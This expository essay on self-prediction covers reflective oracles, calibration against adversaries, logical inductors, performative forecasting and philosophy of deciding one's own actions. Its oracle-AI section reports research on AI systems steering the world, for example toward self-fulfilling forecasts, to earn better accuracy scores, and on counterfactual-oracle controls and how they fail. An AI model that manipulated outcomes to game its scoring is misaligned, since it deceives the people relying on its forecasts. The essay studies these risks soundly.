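Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and plans the best sequence of actions given all of them. In 2023 Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed a variant, Self-AIXI. Instead of planning, it uses a second set of beliefs, about its own behaviour, and chooses the action that looks best if it goes on to behave as those beliefs predict. Wyeth and colleagues think this may also describe humans, since we make plans without knowing whether we will follow them.

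Suppose an agent can take £5 now or accept a job that pays £10 if the agent turns up tomorrow and nothing otherwise. AIXI plans for both days and accepts the job. Self-AIXI first consults its beliefs about whether it will turn up. If they give a 40% chance, the job's expected value is £4, so Self-AIXI takes the £5.

These beliefs are about an agent whose choices depend on them, so this is another answer equation. To learn to predict itself, Self-AIXI must give some probability to the strategy it is actually following. Catt and colleagues assumed that it does, without constructing a class of strategies for which this is true. Wyeth and colleagues show that the strategies computable with a reflective oracle form such a class. The agent can hold beliefs that give some probability to every strategy in the class, and choosing by those beliefs is itself a strategy in the class.

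An agent with consistent beliefs about itself can still make bad decisions. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025), which builds on Self-AIXI, repeats the claim that Self-AIXI comes to do as well as AIXI under suitable assumptions, but adds that it must explore enough. One of these assumptions is, roughly, that the agent doesn't underestimate its prospects much more after an unusual action than after its usual ones. This assumption can fail in the job offer example. The agent would turn up tomorrow, because it would then be choosing between £10 and nothing. But while it keeps taking the £5, it never sees itself turn up, so it goes on valuing the job at £4. Wyeth and colleagues wrote that nobody had shown that the assumption holds for any particular classes of strategies and environments. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025)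 reports that it fails for beliefs that favour simpler hypotheses in the way AIXI's do.

### The reflective universal inductor

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about its environment. Meulemans and colleagues combine the two. Their agents consider whole universes, each a single program that produces both the agent's actions and everything it observes. The agent's actions can then be evidence about the rest of the world.

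This matters when an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. An agent that holds its prediction of the copy fixed will defect, since it gets 2 more points by defecting if the copy cooperates and 1 more if the copy defects. An agent that expects the copy to make the same choice compares 3 points for cooperating with 1 for defecting, so it cooperates. Whether this is rational is disputed, because choosing to cooperate does not cause the copy to cooperate. The players that Fallenstein and colleagues model reason causally and would defect.

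These agents also need a grain of truth, because their universe contains an agent with beliefs about that universe. Meulemans and colleagues show that reflective oracles can provide it. They also propose an alternative, the reflective universal inductor, which is a single predictor that combines the predictions of a large class of programs, weighted by a fixed prior. Its oracle accepts only questions about whether the inductor, given a sequence of 0s and 1s, assigns a probability above p to the next digit being 1, or to its being 0. The combined programs can call this oracle, so the inductor's predictions depend on programs that depend on its predictions. Meulemans and colleagues prove that this circular dependence has a consistent solution.

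The inductor differs from a reflective oracle in how it treats programs that never halt. Suppose one program in the mixture predicts that the next digit is 1, and another runs forever. A reflective oracle can count the second program as predicting 1, 0 or anything in between. The inductor leaves it out, as does Ray Solomonoff's original theory of prediction, on which AIXI is based. This removes an arbitrary choice, but Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that it makes little practical difference when the universe is computable, because predictions made with a reflective oracle still converge to the truth.

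In return, the inductor is more restrictive than a reflective oracle. All agents that use it must start from the same prior, whereas agents that share a reflective oracle can have different priors. For each digit it outputs, a program must also set a limit on its oracle calls before making any. An agent can therefore plan only a limited number of steps ahead, while a reflective oracle lets it plan for an infinite future.

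## Forecasts that are revised over time

So far we have asked whether a single answer is correct. When a forecaster gives a long sequence of forecasts, we can instead judge its record, including on questions about itself. A forecaster that gives a 70% chance of rain isn't wrong just because the day stays dry, but if it forecasts 70% on a hundred days and rain falls on only thirty of them, its forecasts are bad.

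### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if, in the long run, it rains on about 70% of the days when it forecasts a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, illustrate the value of this with a traveller in an unfamiliar city. If the local forecasts are calibrated, she can follow a simple rule, such as taking out her umbrella whenever the forecast is above 70%, without studying past forecasts. They also describe an online retailer whose staff had learned to buy more stock than an old, uncalibrated model suggested. When a more accurate, calibrated model replaced it, the retailer lost money until the staff adjusted.

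Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast informative. *Predictions as statements and decisions* points out that a forecaster that always gives a probability of 1/2 can be well calibrated but poor. If wet and dry days alternate, for example, anyone who notices the pattern can do much better.

### The liar question as a weather forecast

Suppose an adversary controls the weather and makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%. This is a daily version of the probabilistic liar. If the forecaster is deterministic, the past record determines its next forecast, so an adversary that knows the forecaster's method can work out the forecast in advance.

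The table shows ten days of this weather for a forecaster that uses Laplace's rule. If k of the first n − 1 days were rainy, its forecast for day n is (k + 1)/(n + 1).

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 50% | 33% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 43% | 50% | 44% | 50% | 45% |
| Rain | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |

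The overall record looks good because the average forecast is 46% and it rained on half the days, even though it never rained after a forecast of 50% and always rained after a lower one.

No other deterministic method does better, because every forecast is off by at least 50 percentage points. It always rains after a forecast below 50% and never rains after a forecast of 50% or more.

A good overall average is much easier to achieve than calibration. In *Defensive Forecasting*, Vovk, Takemura and Shafer describe a forecaster that gives a 100% chance of rain if the number of rainy days so far is greater than the sum of its forecasts, and 0% if it is smaller. The sum never differs from the number of rainy days by more than 1, so the forecaster's average is almost perfect even against our adversary, which makes it wrong every day.

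*On Sequences with Non-Learnable Subsequences* (2008) credits the statistician D. Oakes with the first sequences on which no deterministic forecaster can be calibrated. Vovk and colleagues attribute the 50% rule to A. P. Dawid. *Approachability, Regret and Calibration; implications and equivalences* (2013) calls Oakes and Dawid's idea simple but highly unstable, because it depends on the exact definition of calibration. If we group all forecasts from 45% to 55%, a forecaster that alternates between 49% and 51% looks calibrated.

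The philosopher Hilary Putnam had already used a diagonal argument against computable forecasters in 1963. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* explains that he thought of a system of inductive logic as a design for a learning machine. We can reconstruct his argument by multiplying the probabilities that the forecaster gave to each day's actual weather. The adversary always chooses weather to which the forecaster gave a probability of at most 1/2, so the probability of the first n days is at most (1/2)ⁿ. For the ten days in the table, it is 1 in 2,772. The probability of the infinite sequence is therefore 0. If the forecaster is a program, another program can generate the same sequence by running the forecaster and applying the adversary's rule. So for every computable forecaster, there is a computable pattern to which it gives probability 0.

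Solomonoff's theory of prediction avoids Putnam's problem by giving every computable sequence a positive probability, but no program can compute these probabilities. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) points out that any computable approximation brings the problem back. Different approximations may also never agree, although long-run agreement was one of the theory's main attractions.

### Choosing the forecast at random

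Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster can guarantee calibration, even when an adversary chooses the weather, if it chooses its forecasts partly at random. The adversary may know the probability of each forecast, but it must choose the weather before it learns which forecast the forecaster has drawn.

Foster and Hart explain such results through what they call forecast hedging, in which the forecaster chooses today's forecast so that its error tends to offset past errors. A simple procedure shows how this works.

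1. The forecaster uses only the forecasts 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. For each of them it keeps a total, the number of rainy days after that forecast minus the number it should have expected. A positive total means that it has rained too often.
2. The total for 0% cannot be negative, and the total for 100% cannot be positive. So either some forecast has a total of 0, or there are two neighbouring forecasts where the lower one has a positive total and the higher one a negative total.
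3. If a total is 0, the forecaster uses that forecast. Otherwise, it chooses at random between the two neighbours, with odds that balance their totals. If the total is 3 for 40% and −1 for 50%, it chooses 40% with probability 1/4 and 50% with probability 3/4, because 1/4 × 3 = 3/4 × 1.
4. Rain would make the record worse if the draw was 40% and better if it was 50%. A dry day would do the reverse. Since the adversary has to decide before the draw, the expected harm and the expected benefit nearly cancel whichever it chooses.

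They don't cancel completely because the two forecasts are 10 points apart, so a finer scale gives better calibration.

The guarantee fails if the adversary sees the forecast before choosing the weather, because the adversary can then again make it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%. A reflective oracle avoids this problem because it predicts only a program's odds.

Foster and Hart call "forecasting" a misnomer here and suggest "backcasting", because the forecaster only ensures that its past record tends to improve and doesn't predict tomorrow's weather. This is a fair description, and it explains how the method can work without any assumptions about the weather.

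### Letting the adversary see the forecast

Vovk and colleagues let the adversary see the forecast before it chooses the weather, and it can respond in any way. They restrict how we test the forecasts.

The tester is a gambler called Skeptic. If the forecaster gives rain a probability of p, Skeptic can buy or sell tickets at a price of p, and each ticket pays 1 if it rains. Skeptic's profit measures how badly the forecaster is doing.

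1. Skeptic announces a rule S, where S(p) is the number of tickets he will buy if the forecast is p. A negative number means that he will sell. S must be continuous, so a tiny change in the forecast cannot cause a sudden change in his bet.
2. If S(p) = 0 for some p, the forecaster announces that p, and Skeptic bets nothing.
3. Otherwise, by continuity, S is either always positive or always negative. If Skeptic always buys, the forecaster announces 1, and no ticket can pay more than it cost. If he always sells, it announces 0, and he receives nothing for tickets that might pay out.
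4. The adversary sees the forecast and chooses the weather. Skeptic cannot make a profit in any of these cases.

To test calibration, Skeptic looks for errors in the record. If it has rained too often after forecasts near 40%, he buys tickets whenever the forecast is near 40% again. If the forecaster remained badly calibrated, he would get rich by making enough of these bets across the range from 0 to 1. The forecaster can prevent him from making any profit, so its forecasts must be calibrated, at least when we group nearby forecasts with gradual boundaries.

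Under the 50% rule, the forecasts approach 50%. They are still badly calibrated, because it rains after every forecast below 50% and never after any other. Someone who could read the forecasts exactly would see the bad calibration, but Vovk and colleagues point out that no continuous test, and no observer with limited precision, can detect it.

A simplified version of the method was also tested on 1,000 random digits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, followed by 1,000 zeros and then 1,000 ones. On the random digits, its forecasts were almost the same as those of Laplace's rule. They fell fairly quickly when the zeros began, and later rose towards 1, pausing around 0.5. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (2025) describes the general approach as correcting past mistakes rather than foreseeing the future.

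| | Foster and Vohra | Vovk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the adversary sees before choosing | the odds of each forecast | the forecast itself |
| How it may respond | in any way | in any way |
| How we test the forecasts | each forecast value separately | nearby values together, with gradual boundaries |
| Source of the guarantee | randomness | continuity of the test |

Foster and Hart argue that weakening the test does little harm to decision makers. If someone is almost indifferent between taking an umbrella and leaving it at home, it hardly matters whether the forecast is 69.9% or 70%. Their argument is reasonable for umbrellas, but not for someone who must act on whether a number is above or below a fixed limit.

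The two methods can also work together. According to *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (2007), Sham Kakade and Foster noticed that some calibration results need very little randomness. When a forecast is already close to 50%, a small random change is enough to prevent an adversary that must choose first from knowing which side of 50% the forecast will fall on.

### Logical inductors

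We know by the end of the day whether it rained, but a mathematical question may take years to settle, so a forecaster may want to revise its credence in the same sentence many times. A program may have to revise its credences, because *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* arrives at credences that no program can compute, even after weakening the usual requirements on credences about arithmetic. A program can still produce a sequence of credences that improves over time.

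*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues, treats these credences as prices. Each day the forecaster sets a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence, and anyone may buy or sell tickets at that price. A ticket pays 1 if the sentence turns out to be true. Meanwhile, a slow but reliable process proves more and more theorems.

Suppose the forecaster always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.5, and a trader buys a ticket every day. Until the proof appears, the trader risks only the money it has spent so far. Afterwards, it gains 0.5 every day without limit. In general, a trader exploits the forecaster if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains do not. Each day, the possible gains and losses are those under any assignment of truth values not ruled out by the theorems proved so far.

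A logical inductor is a forecaster that no efficient trader can exploit. A trader is efficient if it is a program whose running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Traders' bets must also vary continuously with prices, for the same reason that Skeptic's must.

Garrabrant and his colleagues prove that a program can be a logical inductor. Each day, their program combines a growing number of traders, each with a budget, into a single trader. It then looks for prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing, whichever sentences turn out to be true. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist. This is the same idea as Vovk's defence against Skeptic, applied to many sentences at once.

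The inductor has many useful properties because traders cannot exploit it. Its credence in each sentence must converge, because otherwise a trader could repeatedly buy at a low price and sell at a high one. The final credences are also coherent. If no efficient method can predict very late digits of π, the inductor learns to give about 10% credence to the claim that a particular late digit is 7, long before anyone can calculate that digit.

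### What an inductor knows about its own credences

An inductor's program can appear in arithmetical sentences, so we can ask it about its own credences. Let φ₁, φ₂, … be a list of sentences, one for each day, that a program can write out efficiently. Let a and b be two probabilities, and choose a list of margins δ₁, δ₂, … that shrink to 0 and that a program can also calculate efficiently. The self-knowledge theorem states that there are errors ε₁, ε₂, …, also shrinking to 0, such that on every day n:

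- If today's credence in φₙ lies between a and b, and is more than δₙ from either of them, the inductor's credence in "Today's credence in φₙ is between a and b" is above 1 − εₙ.
- If today's credence in φₙ lies outside that range by at least δₙ, its credence in the same claim is below εₙ.

Suppose that a is 0.7, b is 0.9 and today's margin is 0.01. If the inductor's credence in φₙ today is 0.75, the inductor gives a high credence to the claim that this credence is between 0.7 and 0.9. If its credence in φₙ is 0.65, the inductor gives the claim a low credence. If its credence in φₙ is 0.705, which is within the margin of 0.7, the theorem guarantees nothing. The theorem also gives no useful guarantee for early days, when the errors may be large.

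This self-knowledge is less exact than that of Christiano's reflective forecaster, but a program can compute an inductor's credences.

### A new liar sentence every day

Let χₙ be the sentence "The inductor's credence in χₙ on day n is below 0.8". By the paradox-resistance theorem, the inductor's credence in χₙ on day n approaches 0.8 as n increases. If 0.8 is replaced by any other rational number strictly between 0 and 1, the credence approaches that number instead.

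The table shows how much a trader could make on each ticket if it knew which side of the threshold the price would fall on.

| Price of χₙ on day n | χₙ is | Best trade | Profit per ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | true | buy | 0.3 |
| 0.79999 | true | buy | 0.20001 |
| 0.80001 | false | sell | 0.80001 |
| 0.9 | false | sell | 0.9 |

1. Suppose that the price were 0.7 or less on infinitely many days. A trader could buy a ticket on such a day, wait until a calculation confirmed the price, and collect at least 0.3 in profit. It could then do the same again, without limit, and so exploit the inductor.
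2. Suppose that the price were 0.9 or more on infinitely many days. A trader could sell a ticket each time and never have to pay out.
3. The same argument works for any fixed gap above or below 0.8, however small. So the price must eventually come within any given distance of 0.8 and stay there.

The table shows that large profits are still possible when the price is extremely close to 0.8. But to collect them, a trader would have to buy at every price below 0.8 and sell at every other price, and that rule isn't continuous. A continuous trader that buys at 0.79 and sells at 0.81 must do nothing at some price in between, and the inductor can choose that price. Traders can become more precise over time, but the inductor's prices also move closer to 0.8.

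A trader could also ignore the exact price and buy a ticket every day for about 0.8. This would make money if χₙ were true on, say, 90% of days in the long run, and selling every day would make money if it were true on only 70%. The proportion of true sentences must therefore keep returning to about 80%, although the theorem doesn't prevent it from drifting away in between.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* compares this to a question from a friend who has a precise brain scanner. The friend asks how confident you are that your confidence in this very claim will be below 80% at 10 a.m. tomorrow. If you become sure that it will be, your confidence is too high for the claim to be true, but if you become sure that it won't be, your confidence is low enough to make the claim true. Your confidence ends up so close to 80% that you can't tell whether the scanner will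 show it above or below.

The uncertainty about each sentence is temporary. Once day 1,000 has passed, anyone with enough computing power can calculate that day's credence exactly and see whether χ₁₀₀₀ was true. The inductor's credence in χ₁₀₀₀ then goes to 0 or 1, but by that time it faces new liar sentences.

Inductors also satisfy a less precise version of van Fraassen's principle that we should trust our future credences. Consider a liar sentence with a threshold of 0.5 for some future day. On the assumption that its credence in the sentence that day will be exactly 0.5, an inductor gives the sentence a very low credence, because the sentence would be false. If the assumption is only that its future credence will be extremely close to 0.5, the inductor gives the sentence a credence of about 0.5.

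### What logical inductors still lack

Like Christiano's forecaster, an inductor cannot always know its current credence exactly, because of the liar sentences.

The algorithm is also far too slow to be useful. Garrabrant and his colleagues acknowledge that it uses resources inefficiently and that most of their guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that takes. For example, the credence in χₙ will eventually stay within 0.01 of the threshold, but we can't tell from the theorem when.

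The inductor also cannot always generalise from particular cases. If the usual axioms of arithmetic are consistent, it learns to be almost certain that they produce no contradiction within any given length of proof. But its credence that they never produce one stays below 1, because the axioms cannot prove their own consistency. It therefore violates the Gaifman condition. This is hard to avoid. *Logical Induction* cites a proof by Will Sawin and Abram Demski that no computable process can approach credences that satisfy it along with some other modest requirements.

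Finally, credences near the threshold don't give a yes-or-no answer. Suppose we change the threshold in χₙ to 0.5 and have the inductor answer no when its credence is below 0.5 and yes otherwise. χₙ is then true exactly when the inductor answers no, so it is the liar question again. The credence approaches 0.5, but the answer is wrong every day.

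## Forecasts read by the agent they are about

People often respond to forecasts about themselves, whereas weather would respond to a forecast only if an adversary controlled it. If a traffic service forecasts that a coast road will be quiet, drivers switch to it and the road fills up. According to *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), the economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible because any forecast with enough authority would change the economy and so invalidate itself.

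Let x be the published forecast and f(x) the outcome that follows its publication. We call f the reaction function. The forecast is correct if x = f(x). This is the answer equation, except that f now depends on how readers behave.

### When a correct public forecast exists

The economists Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) asked in *The Predictability of Social Events* when a public forecast can come true even though it changes what people do. They studied prices, and Herbert Simon studied elections in a paper of the same year. Both papers showed that a correct public forecast exists if the outcome stays within fixed limits and changes continuously with the forecast. This follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, as does the existence of consistent degrees of truth.

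Here are three reaction functions.

| Example | Outcome f(x) after a forecast of x | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of drivers who take the coast road | 0.7 − 0.4x | 0.5 |
| Share of depositors who withdraw their money from a bank | 3x² − 2x³ | 0, 0.5 and 1 |
| Share of votes for a proposal | 0.6 if x is below 0.5, otherwise 0.4 | none |

Suppose that 60% of drivers would take the coast road if there were no forecast, and that when the service publishes a forecast x, the share who take it is 0.7 − 0.4x. If the service publishes 60%, some of those drivers avoid the road and only 46% take it. The forecast is correct only if x = 0.7 − 0.4x, so the service has to publish 50%.

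To calculate this number, the service has to know the reaction function. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that this requires knowing how much people will believe the forecast. If half the drivers ignore it, the reaction function becomes 0.65 − 0.2x, and the correct forecast rises to about 54%. So a forecaster might never find the correct forecast, even though it exists.

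The service could also learn by trial and error. If it publishes the previous day's outcome each morning, starting with 60%, its forecasts are 60%, 46%, 51.6%, 49.4% and so on. Each error is 40% of the one before, so the forecasts approach 50%. This works only if drivers keep reacting the same way. Palacio-Vera studies a model in which people revise their expectations after each mistake. In that model, when enough people do the opposite of what they expect others to do, as these drivers do, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is. This holds even if the forecaster doesn't know how much people believe the forecast.

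In the voting example, supporters of the proposal stay at home if the forecast puts its vote at 50% or more. A forecast below 50% leads to a result of 60%, and a forecast of 50% or more leads to a result of 40%, so every forecast is wrong by at least 10 points.

Real voters would probably not all lose interest at the same point. Suppose support falls steadily from 60% to 40% as the forecast rises from 49% to 51%. The reaction function is now continuous, and a forecast of 50% is correct. But a forecast of 50.1% would produce a result of 49%, so the forecaster has almost no room for error.

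Critics have therefore attacked the assumption of continuity more than the mathematics. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982) contends that Simon's argument depends mainly on claims about society, which Brouwer's theorem cannot establish. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) cites Richard Henshel's view that continuous reactions conflict with what we know about social life, so the 1954 results rarely apply. Jordan (1980) found in *On the predictability of economic events* that, under uncertainty, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist even in a well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. The 1954 results do refute Morgenstern's claim that publication always spoils a forecast, but how often they apply depends on how people react to forecasts.

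*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that a forecaster that randomises can learn to be calibrated from the outcomes of its past forecasts, however abruptly people react. In the voting example, it could publish 49% or 50% with nearly equal probability. The result would be 60% after a forecast of 49% and 40% after a forecast of 50%. The forecasts and results would both average about 50%, but each forecast would still be at least 10 points out. Like Vovk's defensive forecasts, these satisfy only tests that treat nearby forecasts almost alike.

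### Choosing between correct forecasts

The bank example has the opposite problem, because three forecasts would be correct. If the forecaster publishes 0%, no customers withdraw their money. If it publishes 50%, half do, and if it publishes 100%, all do. Accuracy therefore gives the forecaster no reason to prefer one of the three, although the bank's customers would have a preference.

If the forecaster proceeds by trial and error, its starting point determines where its forecasts end up. If it starts at 40%, its next forecasts are about 35%, 28%, 20% and 10%, and they continue towards 0%. If it starts at 60%, they are about 65%, 72%, 80% and 90%, and they continue towards 100%. It stays at 50% only if it starts there.

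Now let x be the probability of a single event, such as the bank's collapse, with the same reaction function. A forecast of 50% is still correct, because the bank then collapses with probability 1/2. But its expected squared error is 0.25, higher than that of any other forecast, while forecasts of 0% and 100% have no error. Perdomo proves more generally that forecasts can pass every test of calibration and still have the largest possible expected error, because people react to them in ways that make the outcome hard to predict.

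This choice worries some writers on AI safety, who use "oracle" to mean an AI system that only answers questions, not the imaginary device that programs call in the earlier sections. Such a system might be safer than one that acts on goals of its own, but its answers still influence people. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, imagine a trusted oracle that forecasts the stock market. People buy if it forecasts a rise and sell if it forecasts a fall, so either forecast comes true. Ideally, the oracle would choose the forecast that is better for people. But then its designers have to give it good goals, which they hoped to avoid by building an oracle.

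An oracle that chooses its answers to get the best score might also prefer answers that make the world more predictable. Rubi and Johannes warn that the most predictable worlds may be ones in which everyone is dead. This worry is speculative and applies only to an oracle that takes the effects of its answers into account. Rubi and Johannes would like to build an oracle that ignores these effects, but they say nobody knows how to train one reliably.

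An oracle can also arrive at a self-fulfilling forecast without modelling itself. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* describes users who repeat a question while updating the oracle on events, including its own last answer. Each answer takes account of the reaction to the previous one. If f(x) is the answer that follows x, the sequence is x, f(x), f(f(x)) and so on, as in trial and error. Two oracles that receive each other's forecasts could do the same, even if neither has any information about itself.

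### An oracle scored only when nobody reads its answer

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a counterfactual oracle designed to remove the influence of the answer from the score.

1. The oracle writes down its answer.
2. With some small probability, a random event hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
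3. Otherwise, the oracle receives a reward of 0 and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.

The oracle can earn a reward only from a hidden answer, so its best answer is its prediction of what would happen if nobody read it. A hidden answer cannot change the outcome, so for scoring purposes the reaction function is constant and has exactly one fixed point. Alice used the same method when she sealed her prediction of Bob in an envelope, except that people usually read the oracle's answer.

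The answers that people read therefore predict what would have happened if nobody had read them. The oracle would forecast that 60% of drivers would take the coast road, but only 46% would take it after reading the forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated the effect by training a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would have been, plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 with no forecast made 7.8 after a forecast of 6, since 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. The correct public forecast would have been 10.5. During training, the network's error fell to zero on hidden answers but not on published ones.

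The design also requires that the automatic system be able to check the answer, so the oracle can predict whether a medical treatment works only if someone will test the treatment even when the answer stays hidden. Users must not ask a second oracle the same question when the first answer is hidden, because the first oracle might anticipate this and forecast a world in which people have read the second oracle's answer.

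Rubi and Johannes think users would be tempted to do that, perhaps by rephrasing the question. They also consider two companies each asking a counterfactual oracle about the price of semiconductors. Each oracle predicts as if nobody will read its own answer, but accounts for people reading the other's. Together they can then produce a self-fulfilling forecast, although neither would have done so alone. The proposal seems sound for one oracle answering one question, but becomes less reliable as more people use such systems.

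A second design by Armstrong and O'Rourke lets people read every answer but restricts the oracle to a short list of safe answers. This design works best for questions whose best answer stays the same after people read it.

### Do scoring rules reward correct forecasts?

We could also publish every answer and look for a scoring rule that rewards forecasts for being correct after publication. A scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecaster that cannot influence an event gets its best expected score only by reporting its true credence. Squared error, where lower scores are better, is an example. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most research on scoring rules assumes forecasts do not influence the events they predict, and that John McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956.

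Suppose that forecasting a probability x that a concert will sell out makes the actual probability 0.36 + 0.4x. The only correct forecast is 60%.

| Forecast | Chance that follows | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| 0.7 | 0.64 | 0.234 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.232 |
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.234 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.24 |

The forecaster gets its best score by publishing 80%, although the chance is then only 68%. Exaggerating slightly above 60% barely reduces accuracy, but it makes the event more likely, and squared error is lower for events that are closer to certain. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways of improving a score: learning, which means fitting the world better, and steering, which means changing the world so that it is easier to predict.

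Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are reaction functions with a single correct forecast that scores worse than some other forecast. They also show that if we draw a smooth reaction function at random from a suitably spread-out range, the best-scoring forecast is almost never correct, unless it gives some outcome a probability of 0. Chan (2022) reaches a similar conclusion about manipulation in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, and constructs a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation in a model that includes audits.

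For events with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues find a partial remedy. If we know a limit on how strongly people react to a forecast, we can design a scoring rule whose best-scoring forecast is as close as we like to the event's probability after they react. But every such rule has to reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. It might offer a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2.

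Even this is impossible with three or more outcomes. Some reaction functions always leave an error that grows with the forecaster's influence. In simulations with five outcomes and a quadratic rule, the best-scoring forecast was 0.10 away on average from the probabilities that resulted from it, and 0.15 away from the correct forecast.

A rule that rewards nearly correct forecasts can still favour one such forecast over another. In an example by Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI system forecasts the probability of a bank run, and forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be correct if published. Their expected squared errors are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09. The system therefore has a reason to avoid 60%, and a small change to the rule could determine whether it forecasts 10% or 90%.

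The alternative is to stop rewarding the forecaster for its influence. After each forecast, we treat the chance that followed as fixed and find the forecast that would have scored best against it. Under a strictly proper rule, that forecast is the chance itself, so the forecaster publishes it next. In the concert example, this leads from 80% to 68%, then 63.2%, and on towards 60%. If there are several correct forecasts, the starting point determines which one we reach, as it did for the bank. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that this could be safer, since the system would not be selecting an outcome to serve any goal. However, the bank may still fail because of an unlucky first forecast.

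### Forecasting one's own decision

An agent that tries to predict its own decision while making it is both the author and the reader of the forecast. The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argued that the two activities are incompatible or, in Levi's phrase, that "deliberation crowds out prediction".

White (2020) illustrates the argument in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning* with the example of someone deciding whether to get out of bed. Suppose your forecast is that you will probably stay there. If you treat this as a reason to get up, and it persuades you, you will probably get up, so the forecast that gave you the reason no longer holds. Treating it as a reason to stay makes no more sense, because you regard the choice as yours and can overturn the forecast by choosing differently. The forecast is therefore no use in making the decision.

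Spohn and Levi drew the stronger conclusion that an agent cannot assign probabilities to its options at all while choosing between them. James Joyce, a philosopher and decision theorist, replied that there is no need to forbid such probabilities, because they drop out of the calculation. The expected value of an act A is

the sum, over all states S, of P(S given A) × the value of doing A in S.

The value of taking an umbrella depends on the chance of rain and on how much you mind getting wet. It doesn't depend on the probability that you will take it, so you can have such a probability without using it as a reason. The philosopher Alan Hájek also rejects the ban on these probabilities, and holds that predicting your own choice has a place in deliberation. Yang Liu and Huw Price try to identify a defensible part of Levi's thesis and attribute some of the dispute to terminology.

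Joyce's reply works when the agent doesn't care about the forecast itself. Askell (2019), in *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, describes Bob, who does something only if the predicted probability that he will do it is below 50%. If Bob enjoys defying predictions, including his own, he commits no fallacy by taking them into account. His reaction function then jumps, like the voters', and he must either mispredict himself or act against his preferences.

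Askell proposes that we can often predict what deliberating agents will do, but that we cannot always do so when the prediction affects their choice. She notes a possible exception for self-prediction. Bob might be unable to stop himself from forming an accurate prediction between deciding and acting, in which case he could never act against it.

### Planning around one's future choices

Levi's argument concerns only the decision an agent is making now, while White is more interested in predictions about the agent's later decisions. For example, you may want to call your mother on Mother's Day but expect to say something cruel once she is on the phone. You could call and be kind, which would be best, but calling and being cruel would be worse than not calling. Self-AIXI faced a similar choice when it turned down a job because it predicted that it probably would not show up for work.

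White thinks that we have a duty to manage our own faults, which requires predicting them, but that we must not profit from them. He rejects the view that we should ignore a prediction that we will be unkind, on the grounds that being kind is up to us. He also rejects the view that we should choose the act with the highest expected value, treating our later behaviour like any other uncertain event.

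White's example is Pierre, who is bad at keeping secrets. Pierre expects to betray a friend's secret eventually, so he reveals it now to impress some popular people. This breaks what White calls the anti-opportunism constraint, because Pierre uses an expected wrong to gain something that a better person would have had to give up. White accepts revealing the secret now if Pierre does it because he would otherwise reveal it later, when it would do more harm.

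In *Prediction and Decision*, a draft for the Aristotelian Society, Hieronymi (2026) starts instead from cases in which people expect to do what they think they should. Suppose your best friend is sure you will decide to adopt a child, and you trust your friend's judgement. You are then confident that you will decide to adopt, but you haven't decided yet, because you still have to work through the reasons. As you come to see them, you become more confident in the prediction, and you don't have to set it aside to decide.

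She explains this by separating two questions. Evidence helps you answer "Will I adopt the child?", while the advantages and disadvantages of adopting help you answer "Shall I adopt the child?" Evidence can't make the decision for you, and you can still ask the second question when you are certain of the answer to the first. To ask it, you need to believe that the outcome depends on your decision, and you can believe this while being certain what you will decide.

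Hieronymi thinks the call to your mother is a problem because the two questions have different answers. You think you should be kind, but you expect to be cruel. She largely agrees with White about Pierre, but thinks Pierre's mistake lies in his reasons. He thinks impressing people would be a bad reason to betray his friend later, yet he acts on that kind of reason now.

Hieronymi's cases seem to refute the claim that certainty about a decision always prevents an agent from making it. In the adoption case, you would reach the same decision whether or not your friend had predicted it, so the reaction function is constant. Bob's reaction function is not constant, and he still faces the difficulty.

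### Proofs that make themselves true

A prediction can do more damage when the agent is a program that chooses by proving theorems about itself. Let A be the program's action and U its payoff. The program looks for proofs of statements such as "if A = 1, then U = 5", and takes the action with the highest payoff it has found.

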